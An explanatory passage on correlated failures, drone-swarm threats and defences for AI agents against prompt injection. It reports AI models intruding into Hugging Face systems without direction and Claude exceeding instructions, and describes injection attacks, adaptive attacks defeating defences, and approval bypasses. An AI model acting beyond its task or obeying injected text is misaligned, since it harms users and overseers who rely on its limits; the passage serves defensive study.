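A flaw in a component, supplier or signal that many systems share can affect them all at once, which is called a common-mode failure. A worm, by contrast, has to infect one system after another. Sharing greatly increases the number of systems that can fail on the same day, even though it may not change the average number that fail each year.

### The same average with a different worst case

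Suppose each of a million devices has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 fail each year, give or take 32 (one standard deviation). That is roughly three a day, which repair shops could handle.

Now suppose the only danger is a flaw that all the devices share, with a 0.1% chance that someone exploits it in a given year. The average is still 1,000 failures a year, but in any given year either no devices fail (a 99.9% chance) or all million do (a 0.1% chance). Each owner faces the same 0.1% risk as before, but whoever has to deal with all the failures is much worse off.

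Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

where N is the number of devices, p is each device's chance of failing, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two devices. For independent devices ρ is 0, which leaves Np(1−p). If all the devices always fail together, ρ is 1. The term with ρ is large because each of the N devices forms a pair with N−1 others, and every pair adds to the variance.

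In practical terms, ρ shows how much one failure reveals about the next. If one device has failed, the chance that another particular device fails in the same year is p + ρ(1−p). For the million devices in the example:

| ρ | Chance that a second device fails, given that one has | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11% | 318 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 3,161 |
| 1 | 100% | 31,607 |

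A correlation of 0.0001 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, but it would be almost impossible to notice in a test of a few hundred devices. A manufacturer that tests devices one at a time can therefore measure p well and still know very little about how bad its worst year could be.

### How an attack reaches so many

A single flaw can reach many people most directly through shared software. An attacker who finds a flaw in an autopilot can try it on every brand of drone that uses that autopilot. Similarly, many companies build their AI agents on the same few language models, so a prompt injection that works on one product may also work on competing products.

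Suppose a million agents read the same web page, and the injection on it has a 1% success rate. On average, the attacker compromises 10,000 agents. If the attempts are independent, the number will usually be within about 100 of that. But agents that use the same model and read the same text probably won't behave independently. The 1% may be an average over many wordings, most of which almost never work and a few of which almost always do.

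In the extreme case, one wording in 100 works on every agent and the other 99 work on none. An attacker who picked a wording at random would have a 1% chance of compromising all one million agents. An attacker who tested the wordings on a private copy of the agent could find the one that works and publish only that. For a million similar agents, a 1% average success rate can therefore mean far more than 10,000 compromised agents, although many of them might have no access to anything valuable.

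An attacker who gains access to a central server or credential can reach many devices without finding a flaw in any of them. One login gave access to thousands of robot vacuums, and a malicious file on one update server led the German armed forces to ground their Quantum Systems drones. Interference with a shared signal such as GPS only affects receivers within range. Interference over the North Sea disrupted GPS on about 80 aircraft but did not affect aircraft over Spain. A fault in the satellite system itself would not be limited by distance, and it could also affect mobile networks and power grids that get their time from the satellites.

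People can suffer from a failure without owning any of the devices. If a payment company's computers stop, shops that use it can't take cards, and shoppers who have never heard of the company may be unable to buy food. The harm depends partly on whether backups outlast the outage. A hospital that can work on paper for eight hours may get through a six-hour outage with some delays, but a two-day outage could force it to send patients elsewhere. If neighbouring hospitals use the same system, they may be unable to take those patients. Power and transport failures can also keep staff and supplies from arriving.

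Automation increases the number of targets worth attacking. An attacker who wants money gains on average if

p × v > c

where p is the chance of success, v is the value of what the attacker can steal and c is the cost of one attempt. With a 1% chance of success and a cost of $1,000 an attempt, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost to $1, any target worth more than $100 will do, which includes most people with a bank account. In July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI models under evaluation intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human attacker directing them.

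### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

The best-known recent common-mode failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, a program that protects companies' computers from malware. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*, the update included malware signatures, the patterns Falcon uses to recognise harmful software. Windows machines began to crash because security programs like Falcon run deep inside the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer.

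Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) points out that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices. But CrowdStrike's customers include many businesses that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and that its effects continued into the following week. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights but had largely recovered by the next day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024).

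The number of devices that fail is a poor guide to the number of people affected. If crashes on a few hundred computers led airlines to cancel a thousand flights with 150 passengers each, they would disrupt 150,000 people's journeys. The same number of crashes on home computers would affect only a few hundred households.

Many of the computers in the CrowdStrike failure were soon working again because their owners only had to delete a faulty file. An attacker who controlled the same update channel might have done much more lasting damage, for example by erasing data.

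### The Salesloft Drift theft of 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service access an account at another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from one business after another.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the investigation, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers used access that businesses had deliberately given to their chat agent. They exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, so one theft could lead to more. Google's account describes no prompt injection and no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

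CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who explained that the attackers had a program that automated the theft for each one. A person stealing from one organisation a day would have taken almost two years.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which cut off this access for every customer at once. Revoking the tokens did not recover the stolen data or change any passwords the attackers had found in it. Salesloft initially indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were at risk, but by 28 August Google had found that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to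 Drift as potentially stolen.

Reports of both events are much clearer about what failed than about who suffered:

| Event | Systems reached | People inconvenienced | People physically harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure (accident) | 8.5 million devices | Passengers on thousands of cancelled flights, and users of hospitals and public services; total unknown | No count in the reports of the time |
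| Salesloft Drift theft (attack) | Data from possibly more than 700 organisations | Staff who had to replace keys and check for intrusions, and people whose details the attackers copied; total unknown | None reported |

The outage may have harmed people even though there is no count of them. When a hospital postpones a test and the patient gets worse a month later, it can be hard to tell whether the outage was the cause. But it would be misleading to describe 8.5 million crashed computers as 8.5 million victims.

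### Whether drone swarms could be weapons of mass destruction

The largest physical harm that anyone projects from drones is a deliberate mass killing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny autonomous drones hunt people down. Russell (2022) argues that autonomous weapons are likely to become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The argument depends on five claims:

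1. Small drones can find and attack people without human supervision.
2. Without supervision, a few people can launch thousands of drones.
3. Someone can build that many and get them to the target.
4. Enough of them would get past the defences to kill on a massive scale.
5. A government or group would be willing to use them this way.

Few experts dispute that small drones can attack people by themselves. Russell writes that all the component technologies existed by 2015, and cites a UN report that autonomous Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose a target itself and bombed it, using a map drawn by a person. Even Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and the film's best-known critic, accepts that the technology exists, according to Mind Matters (2018).

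Autonomous weapons can be used in large numbers because they don't need individual human supervision. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast interview, Russell compares them to Google's search service, which can answer twice as many queries if the company buys twice as many computers. An army whose drones each need a pilot can't expand just by buying more drones, because it also needs more pilots.

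Coordinating thousands of drones is harder. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defines a swarm as a group of drones that adjust their behaviour by communicating with each other, and describes a US test with 103 small drones. A display of about a thousand drones at the 2018 Olympics was not a swarm in this sense, because each followed a preprogrammed path. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine uses small swarms under a single pilot, with people deciding in advance about the use of lethal force. But Russell's argument requires only large numbers of drones. Without communication, thousands of drones would sometimes attack the same targets, but they could still kill many people.

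#### Payload and logistics

Small drones are cheap and easy to hide, but they can't carry much. Kallenborn notes that a heavier payload shortens a drone's flight time, and that wind and rain can stop small ones. Russell replies that a very small explosive charge is enough to kill one unprotected person at close range, which is why he worries more about tiny drones than about robotic tanks. A larger drone can fly farther and do more damage, but air defences can detect it and shoot it down more easily.

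In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell named mass production as the remaining barrier. The war in Ukraine has since made it less of a barrier, at least for large states. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year. However, a factory that can make ordinary drones cannot necessarily make reliable autonomous ones.

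Getting the drones to the target is harder than making them. Ukraine did this in June 2025, when it attacked Russian airbases. *From Autonomy to Swarms* (Kallenborn and Sullivan, 2025) reports that Ukrainian special forces hid 117 small drones in trucks, had unwitting Russian drivers park near five bases, and launched all the drones. The attack shows that a state can secretly place about a hundred drones deep inside a hostile country.

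An attack with 100,000 drones would be much harder to hide. The Ukrainian operation used about 23 drones per base, and at that ratio 100,000 drones would need more than 4,000 launch sites. If each site had only a 0.1% chance of being discovered before the attack, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 2%. Russell imagines a million tiny drones packed into one shipping container. That would remove the need for many sites, but one inspection could then stop the whole attack.

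#### Defences and willingness

Scharre told Breaking Defense that jamming, high-powered microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones can all stop small drones, and that defenders will invest more as the threat grows. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. However, many of these defences have had little testing against large swarms, jamming the command link doesn't stop a drone that operates without one, and most civilians have no protection.

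A large enough attack can get many drones past even strong defences. If someone launches 10,000 drones, 80% work properly and defences stop 90% of those, 800 get through. If they launch 100,000 and the percentages stay the same, 8,000 get through. The number could be higher still if the defence relies on interceptors, because it may run out of them. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether stopping a drone costs less than adding one. Lasers and guns are much cheaper to fire than missiles.

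Experts still disagree about who is winning this race. Choussat (2026) argues that few barriers remain to the mass deployment of such weapons, and Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Countering the Swarm*, expect cheap drones to pose an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future war. Kallenborn earlier judged that swarms would be highly effective against unprotected people, but less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and less reliable than nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

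Scharre mainly doubts the film's assumptions about people and institutions, which are that governments will mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, fail to defend against them and let terrorists get them, and that the terrorists will manage large coordinated attacks. He has a point about terrorists. In the podcast, Kallenborn recalls that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion dollars in resources and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Russell answers that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous weapons, and that some 75 million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands.

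Governments might also build swarms for battle. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that swarms can help armies attack again where cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops. An army that bought swarms for this purpose could later use them against civilians, or lose some to a group that would.

Kallenborn and Russell disagree about what distinguishes such swarms. Kallenborn counts only armed swarms that both move and choose targets by themselves as weapons of mass destruction, partly because they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Russell considers the debate about accuracy a distraction, since a swarm that recognised people perfectly could target members of one ethnic group. Better recognition would therefore make the attack Russell fears easier, even though it would weaken Kallenborn's case for the label.

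The case that drones could cause mass casualties is fairly strong for a large state attacking poorly defended people nearby, but weak for a small group attacking a distant city. Drones already kill on a large scale in Ukraine, where commanders attribute up to 70–80% of casualties to them. But those deaths come from millions of drones over several years, and mostly from attacks in which a person chose the target. Nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with a single autonomous swarm.

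### What hijacking would change

Hijacking a swarm lets a small group skip the two hardest steps, building the swarm and getting it into position, because the owner has already done both. Russell mentions that attackers could infiltrate autonomous weapons and turn them against their owners, and Kallenborn lists cyberattacks and fake data among the ways to take control of a swarm.

Communication within the swarm could also spread the damage. Kallenborn points out in the podcast that if one drone makes a mistake and passes it to 10,000 others, they all make the same mistake. An attacker who can plant a false target in one drone's data might not have to compromise the rest, so a larger swarm isn't necessarily harder to hijack, even though it is harder to shoot down.

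An attacker who took over a civilian fleet could do much less harm. Civilian drones carry parcels or cameras, not explosives, and only a small part of a fleet is in the air at any moment. If a delivery flight lasts 20 minutes, Zipline's 3,000 deliveries a day in May 2026 would mean an average of about 42 aircraft in flight (3,000 × 20 minutes / 1,440 minutes in a day). At the million deliveries a day that Zipline and Uber are aiming for, the average would be about 14,000. Crashing all of them at once could injure many people and would probably stop drone deliveries everywhere, but most would come down where nobody was standing.

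Hijacking an armed swarm would be far worse, though the attacker could use it only within range of where its owner had deployed it, which might be a front line with few civilians or an airbase next to a city. It could also be unclear who was responsible. A government whose drones attacked a neighbour by mistake would have a reason to blame a hacker, and the neighbour might not believe a government whose drones really had been hijacked.

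### Why most failures stay smaller

Using a variety of software limits how many devices one flaw can affect. Suppose the million devices in the first example run 100 different programs, with 10,000 devices on each. Devices with the same program always fail together, but the programs fail independently. Each year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one program fails, causing all 10,000 devices that run it to fail on the same day. The chance that all million fail in the same year is practically zero.

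This replaces rare catastrophes with more frequent, smaller failures. About one pair of devices in 100 runs the same program, so the average correlation is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 3,161, as in the table. But a flaw that made all million devices fail together once in 100,000 years, on top of ordinary independent failures, would produce almost the same figures. Because the variance formula barely distinguishes these cases, an insurer or regulator has to ask what the devices share as well as how strongly their failures are correlated.

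The software varies less than the brands do, because rival drones may use the same autopilot and rival agents may use the same model. Variety also has a drawback, because 100 small teams of programmers may fix flaws more slowly than one large team would.

Quick detection helps most when harm builds up gradually. If the Salesloft Drift attackers had stolen from organisations at a steady rate and someone had stopped them after five days, more than half of the victims would have escaped. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion there, and OpenAI has since reported finding no other activity of similar severity by its models. Detection helps much less when millions of computers crash within hours, although it still shortens the repairs.

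No flaw in AI agents or civilian drones is publicly known to have physically harmed large numbers of people at once. This is mildly reassuring, but the record is short. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were constant, three years without one would rule out only a chance above 63% a year, with 95% confidence. Ten such years would lower that limit to 26%. The chance is unlikely to be constant, though, since the number of drones and agents is growing and people are giving the agents more to do.

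## Defending AI agents against hijacking

Developers can defend an AI agent by making its model less likely to obey injected text, or by limiting the damage when the model does obey. The best-trained models now resist nearly all attacks in standard tests, but attackers have broken many seemingly strong defences by studying them. Restricting the agent gives stronger protection, and some designs come with guarantees, but a restricted agent usually completes fewer of its owner's tasks.

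### Markers, training and detectors

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. Spotlighting puts special symbols around the text or encodes it, so that the model can identify it as outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to help keep the model on task. Both methods require few resources and can be used with any model, but the model can still follow instructions in the untrusted text.

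Training changes the model itself. Developers hide injections in the emails and web pages of practice tasks, then adjust the model to make the right action more likely. In imitation training, they record what the model does with a clean email and train it to do the same when the email contains an injection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task and receives the reward

U × (1 − A)

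where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's (otherwise each is 0). An agent that refused every task would be safe but useless, so it earns nothing. The drawback is that refusing and obeying the attacker both score 0, which tells the model little about what it did wrong.

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. Its main weakness is false alarms. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A detector can also miss an injection that looks like routine office business, such as a note that company policy requires one more step.

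### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that propose an attack, measure how close it came to succeeding, and revise it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

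Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, but they let through over 95% of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from letting through 2% of the fixed attacks to 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth failed in 71%. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario.

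The attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and could see the detectors' confidence scores. The study therefore shows that these defences can fail, but it doesn't measure how much a criminal would have to spend to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Newer models resist adaptive attacks far better than the ones in this study.

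A defence can look weaker when the tasks change, even if attackers don't adapt to it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign on longer, less predictable tasks, some of which required following harmless instructions from third parties. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on an older benchmark.

### Why more training attacks may not help

To find attacks for training a model, developers often use a second language model, which earns a reward each time it hijacks the first. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether an attacking model that finds more attacks also provides better training material.

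The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tested both copies against three types of attack that were not used in training either copy. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with both training methods.

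The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks on 40 test tasks, followed by the share of ordinary tasks each copy completed. Before training, Qwen completed 62% of the ordinary tasks and Llama 40%.

| Model and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer copy | Hijacked, PISmith copy | Ordinary tasks, RL-Hammer / PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 55% / 61% |
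| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49% / 54% |
| Llama, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 30% / 26% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15% / 16% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40. The largest gap, 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally robust.

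Training did not make Qwen easier to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model. The result suggests that training on thousands of extra attacks can add little protection, but it does not suggest that developers should stop training on attacks.

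He and colleagues think the attack programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's score stagnated or fell as its collection grew.

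Their own attack program earns an additional reward of

S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and E is how well the strategies already found explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack has an E near 1, so it earns almost nothing. This program's score reached about 0.60. After training on its attacks, three models resisted persistent attackers in at least 90% of the 40 test tasks, and Qwen completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The researchers also improved the training method, so greater variety may not account for the whole gain.

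### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that limits what injected text can do even if a model obeys it. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between one model that has tools and another that reads untrusted text.

Suppose Nadia, the travel agent from the earlier example, asks her AI agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025) works through a similar request in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

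1. The software gives the planning model only Nadia's request and descriptions of the tools. The model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The program fetches the email and gives it to the reading model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so its label says that it is untrusted.
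4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks a policy. If the address is one Nadia already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software asks her.

If the email contains hidden instructions to send out Nadia's customer list, the planning model never receives them, and its program has no step that opens the list. The reading model might follow the instructions, but it has no tool to open anything. The attacker can at most make it return a false address, and the policy check then stops the reminder from going there without Nadia's approval. Without labels, the two separate models would have sent the reminder to that address.

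When the software computes a value z from two others, x and y, the labels combine as follows:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, a summary of a public web page and a confidential contract counts as partly untrusted because some of it came from the web. The software may send it only to people who are allowed to read the contract.

### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

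CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, however an attacker words it. The text can still influence a choice already in the plan. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice only when it is overdue, an attacker can make the invoice look overdue. The attacker can also make the model that reads the text write a false summary.

The guarantee is of little use when the user asks the agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, and with the policy checks switched off, injections succeeded in two runs. The checks can block such attacks, but people have to write and maintain the policies.

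Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays the same, so CaMeL leaves it labelled as public even though it reveals that the balance is high. Their own system closes this gap, and a computer has checked the proof. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that a program's running time or the number of times it repeats a step can also reveal secrets.

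Protections can also fail when agents delegate tasks to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted a prompt injection in its database. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

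One defense against hijacking is to send instructions and data separately, and to have the software reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none when instructions and data were separated this way.

### How many tasks CaMeL costs

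AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel, along with attacks planted in the data. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of these tasks, and the revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found much larger drops in task completion. These include tests in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which both propose rival defences.

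| Test | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, revised version | AgentDojo | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| *EvoSafeHarness* | AgentDojo | 41% | 83% with its own defence |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 30% | 61% with its own defence |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | Banking only | 67% | 75% with their own defence |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | Banking only | 38% | 75% with their own defence |

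CaMeL stopped every attack in both rivals' tests. But an attack also fails when the agent stops before finishing the user's task. *MetaPermit* (2026), another rival, reports that in its own tests, much of CaMeL's protection came from such unfinished runs.

Part of the difference comes from the models and from how well each team set up CaMeL. The planning model writes code for data it has never seen, so it needs exact descriptions of what each tool returns, and developers of a rival defence have little incentive to perfect those descriptions. The two banking results are more informative because they used the same model and tasks. Switching on the policies cut the completion rate by almost half, but the results cover only 16 tasks, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

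CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on a set of professional tasks and found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Better design may also help. The system by Garby and colleagues lets the planning model approve a particular use of untrusted data, such as paying the amount stated in a bill, before it sees any of that data. The system completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. In both, the attacker had replaced the payment instructions in a file the user had told the agent to follow.

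*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write the whole program before seeing the screen, including branches for what might appear there.

### Fewer permissions, for less time

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, illustrates why a spending limit is not enough with the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. The guide recommends that such commitments require a separate approval that the agent cannot grant itself.

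The guide also recommends replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that work for one task and soon expire. If stolen at a random moment in its life, a 90-day credential has an average of 45 days left, and a one-hour credential has 30 minutes. The Salesloft Drift attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days, and one-hour tokens would have forced them to keep stealing new ones. Short lifetimes help mainly against theft, though, because a hijacked agent can do its damage in seconds with a valid credential.

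Sandboxing limits an agent further, and it stopped AgentWorm completely in laboratory tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability needs its own settings and many tasks need network access. Zha and Wang found ordinary access controls insufficient against their worm because the agent had permission for every action the worm took.

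### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

Nadia's mail agent has all three. She could make it follow the rule by letting it read only emails from people she knows, removing its access to her mailbox and files, or requiring her approval before it writes to anyone new. Requiring approval leaves the morning summary almost unchanged. Removing access would make the agent useless for this job, although that restriction could suit an agent that researches hotels on the web.

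The rule covers more than data theft, since it also counts control over sensitive systems and the ability to change things. It is much easier to apply than CaMeL because a developer can check it without following each piece of data through a program. But it is cruder, since it treats an agent that can send one fixed reply the same as one that can write to anybody. It also doesn't prevent an agent with only two of the properties from misleading its user.

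An agent can change which properties it has during a session if the order is safe. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without any private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, the rule requires human approval or another reliable check.

### What people can judge

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on a person's judgment when their automatic rules are not enough. A study by Anthropic suggests that people judge poorly when the decisions are technical and frequent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its programming agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

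The company's automated reviewer blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%.

The testers had no files or money at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer. But in its records of real use, people approved nearly every request, which suggests the same habit. About half of the active users of its command-line program have created rules that approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of these users have approved either every command or programs that can run almost anything.

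People pay more attention to decisions they understand. Users reject Claude's plans 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Many of them probably just want a different approach, but they must at least have read the plan. A business owner who can't read code can still easily judge whether she wants to send her customer list to a stranger. An approval request is therefore more useful if it is rare and states the consequence, including who will receive what. The software around the model should fill in those details, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely.

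Approval also has to come from the user. Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome and altered settings in Amazon's Kiro both bypassed it.

### What deployed products do

Anthropic now relies on other models for most of these approvals. In October 2026 it announced that it would make its automated reviewer, auto mode, the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams. The reviewer began in Claude Code, where it has two layers. One scans the text that tools return and adds a warning if it looks like an injection. The other checks risky actions before they happen.

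The second layer is a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so injected text can't reach it directly. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't argue for its action. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can block this just because the user never asked for it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

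In early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

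In July, Trajectory Labs tested 72 injection scenarios for Anthropic, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without the reviewer or approval requests, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so nearly all the resistance came from the models. Automated review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19% to 6%. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the systems in the test. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

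Auto mode does not offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does, because it still relies on a model to judge each risky action. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Better models or guarantees

Some developers expect that models will eventually resist injections well enough to make strict limits unnecessary. Meta, for example, presents its rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Test results give this view some support. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, though these were fixed attacks. Better models also make fewer mistakes, including ones unrelated to injected text, which a guarantee against injections does not address.

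Willison demands guarantees because attackers look for the cases that fail. A database that stopped 99% of SQL injections would not be secure, since an attacker could keep trying until one worked. By this reasoning, a detector or a better-trained model reduces the number of successful attacks but gives the owner no reason to trust the agent with anything valuable. Guarantees require a less flexible agent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from handling arbitrary tasks.

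Which side is right depends partly on what the agent can reach. A guarantee is worth its cost if

a × q × L > f × v

where a is the share of tasks that someone attacks, q is the chance that an attack succeeds without the guarantee, L is the loss from a successful attack, f is the share of tasks that the guarantee prevents the agent from finishing, and v is the value of a finished task. Suppose the guarantee costs 7% of tasks, as in the revised CaMeL paper, and each finished task is worth $5. The right-hand side is then $0.35. If someone attacks one task in 1,000 and 0.2% of attacks succeed, the guarantee is worth having only if a successful attack would cost more than $175,000. If someone attacks one task in ten and 5% of attacks succeed, it is worth having for any loss above $70.

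Nobody has good figures for a, which would probably rise quickly if criminals found an attack that worked on many agents. The owner may also underestimate L, because much of the harm can fall on customers and correspondents who had no say in how the agent works. Both problems strengthen the case for guarantees on an agent that holds other people's data or can move large sums.

The choice can vary by action. An agent could rely on its training alone when it searches, reads and drafts, while fixed rules outside the model control payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. The agent could then complete more tasks than if CaMeL were applied to everything, but the rules would have to cover every tool that can cause serious harm, including any the owner adds later.

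## Keeping a compromised drone within safe limits

Suppose an attacker has got past the defences described so far and can give a delivery drone any command. A small, separate device on board can still keep the drone away from people, as long as the attacker doesn't control that device too. The device only has to measure the drone's position and speed and end the flight before the drone crosses a boundary, which it can do without detecting the attack.

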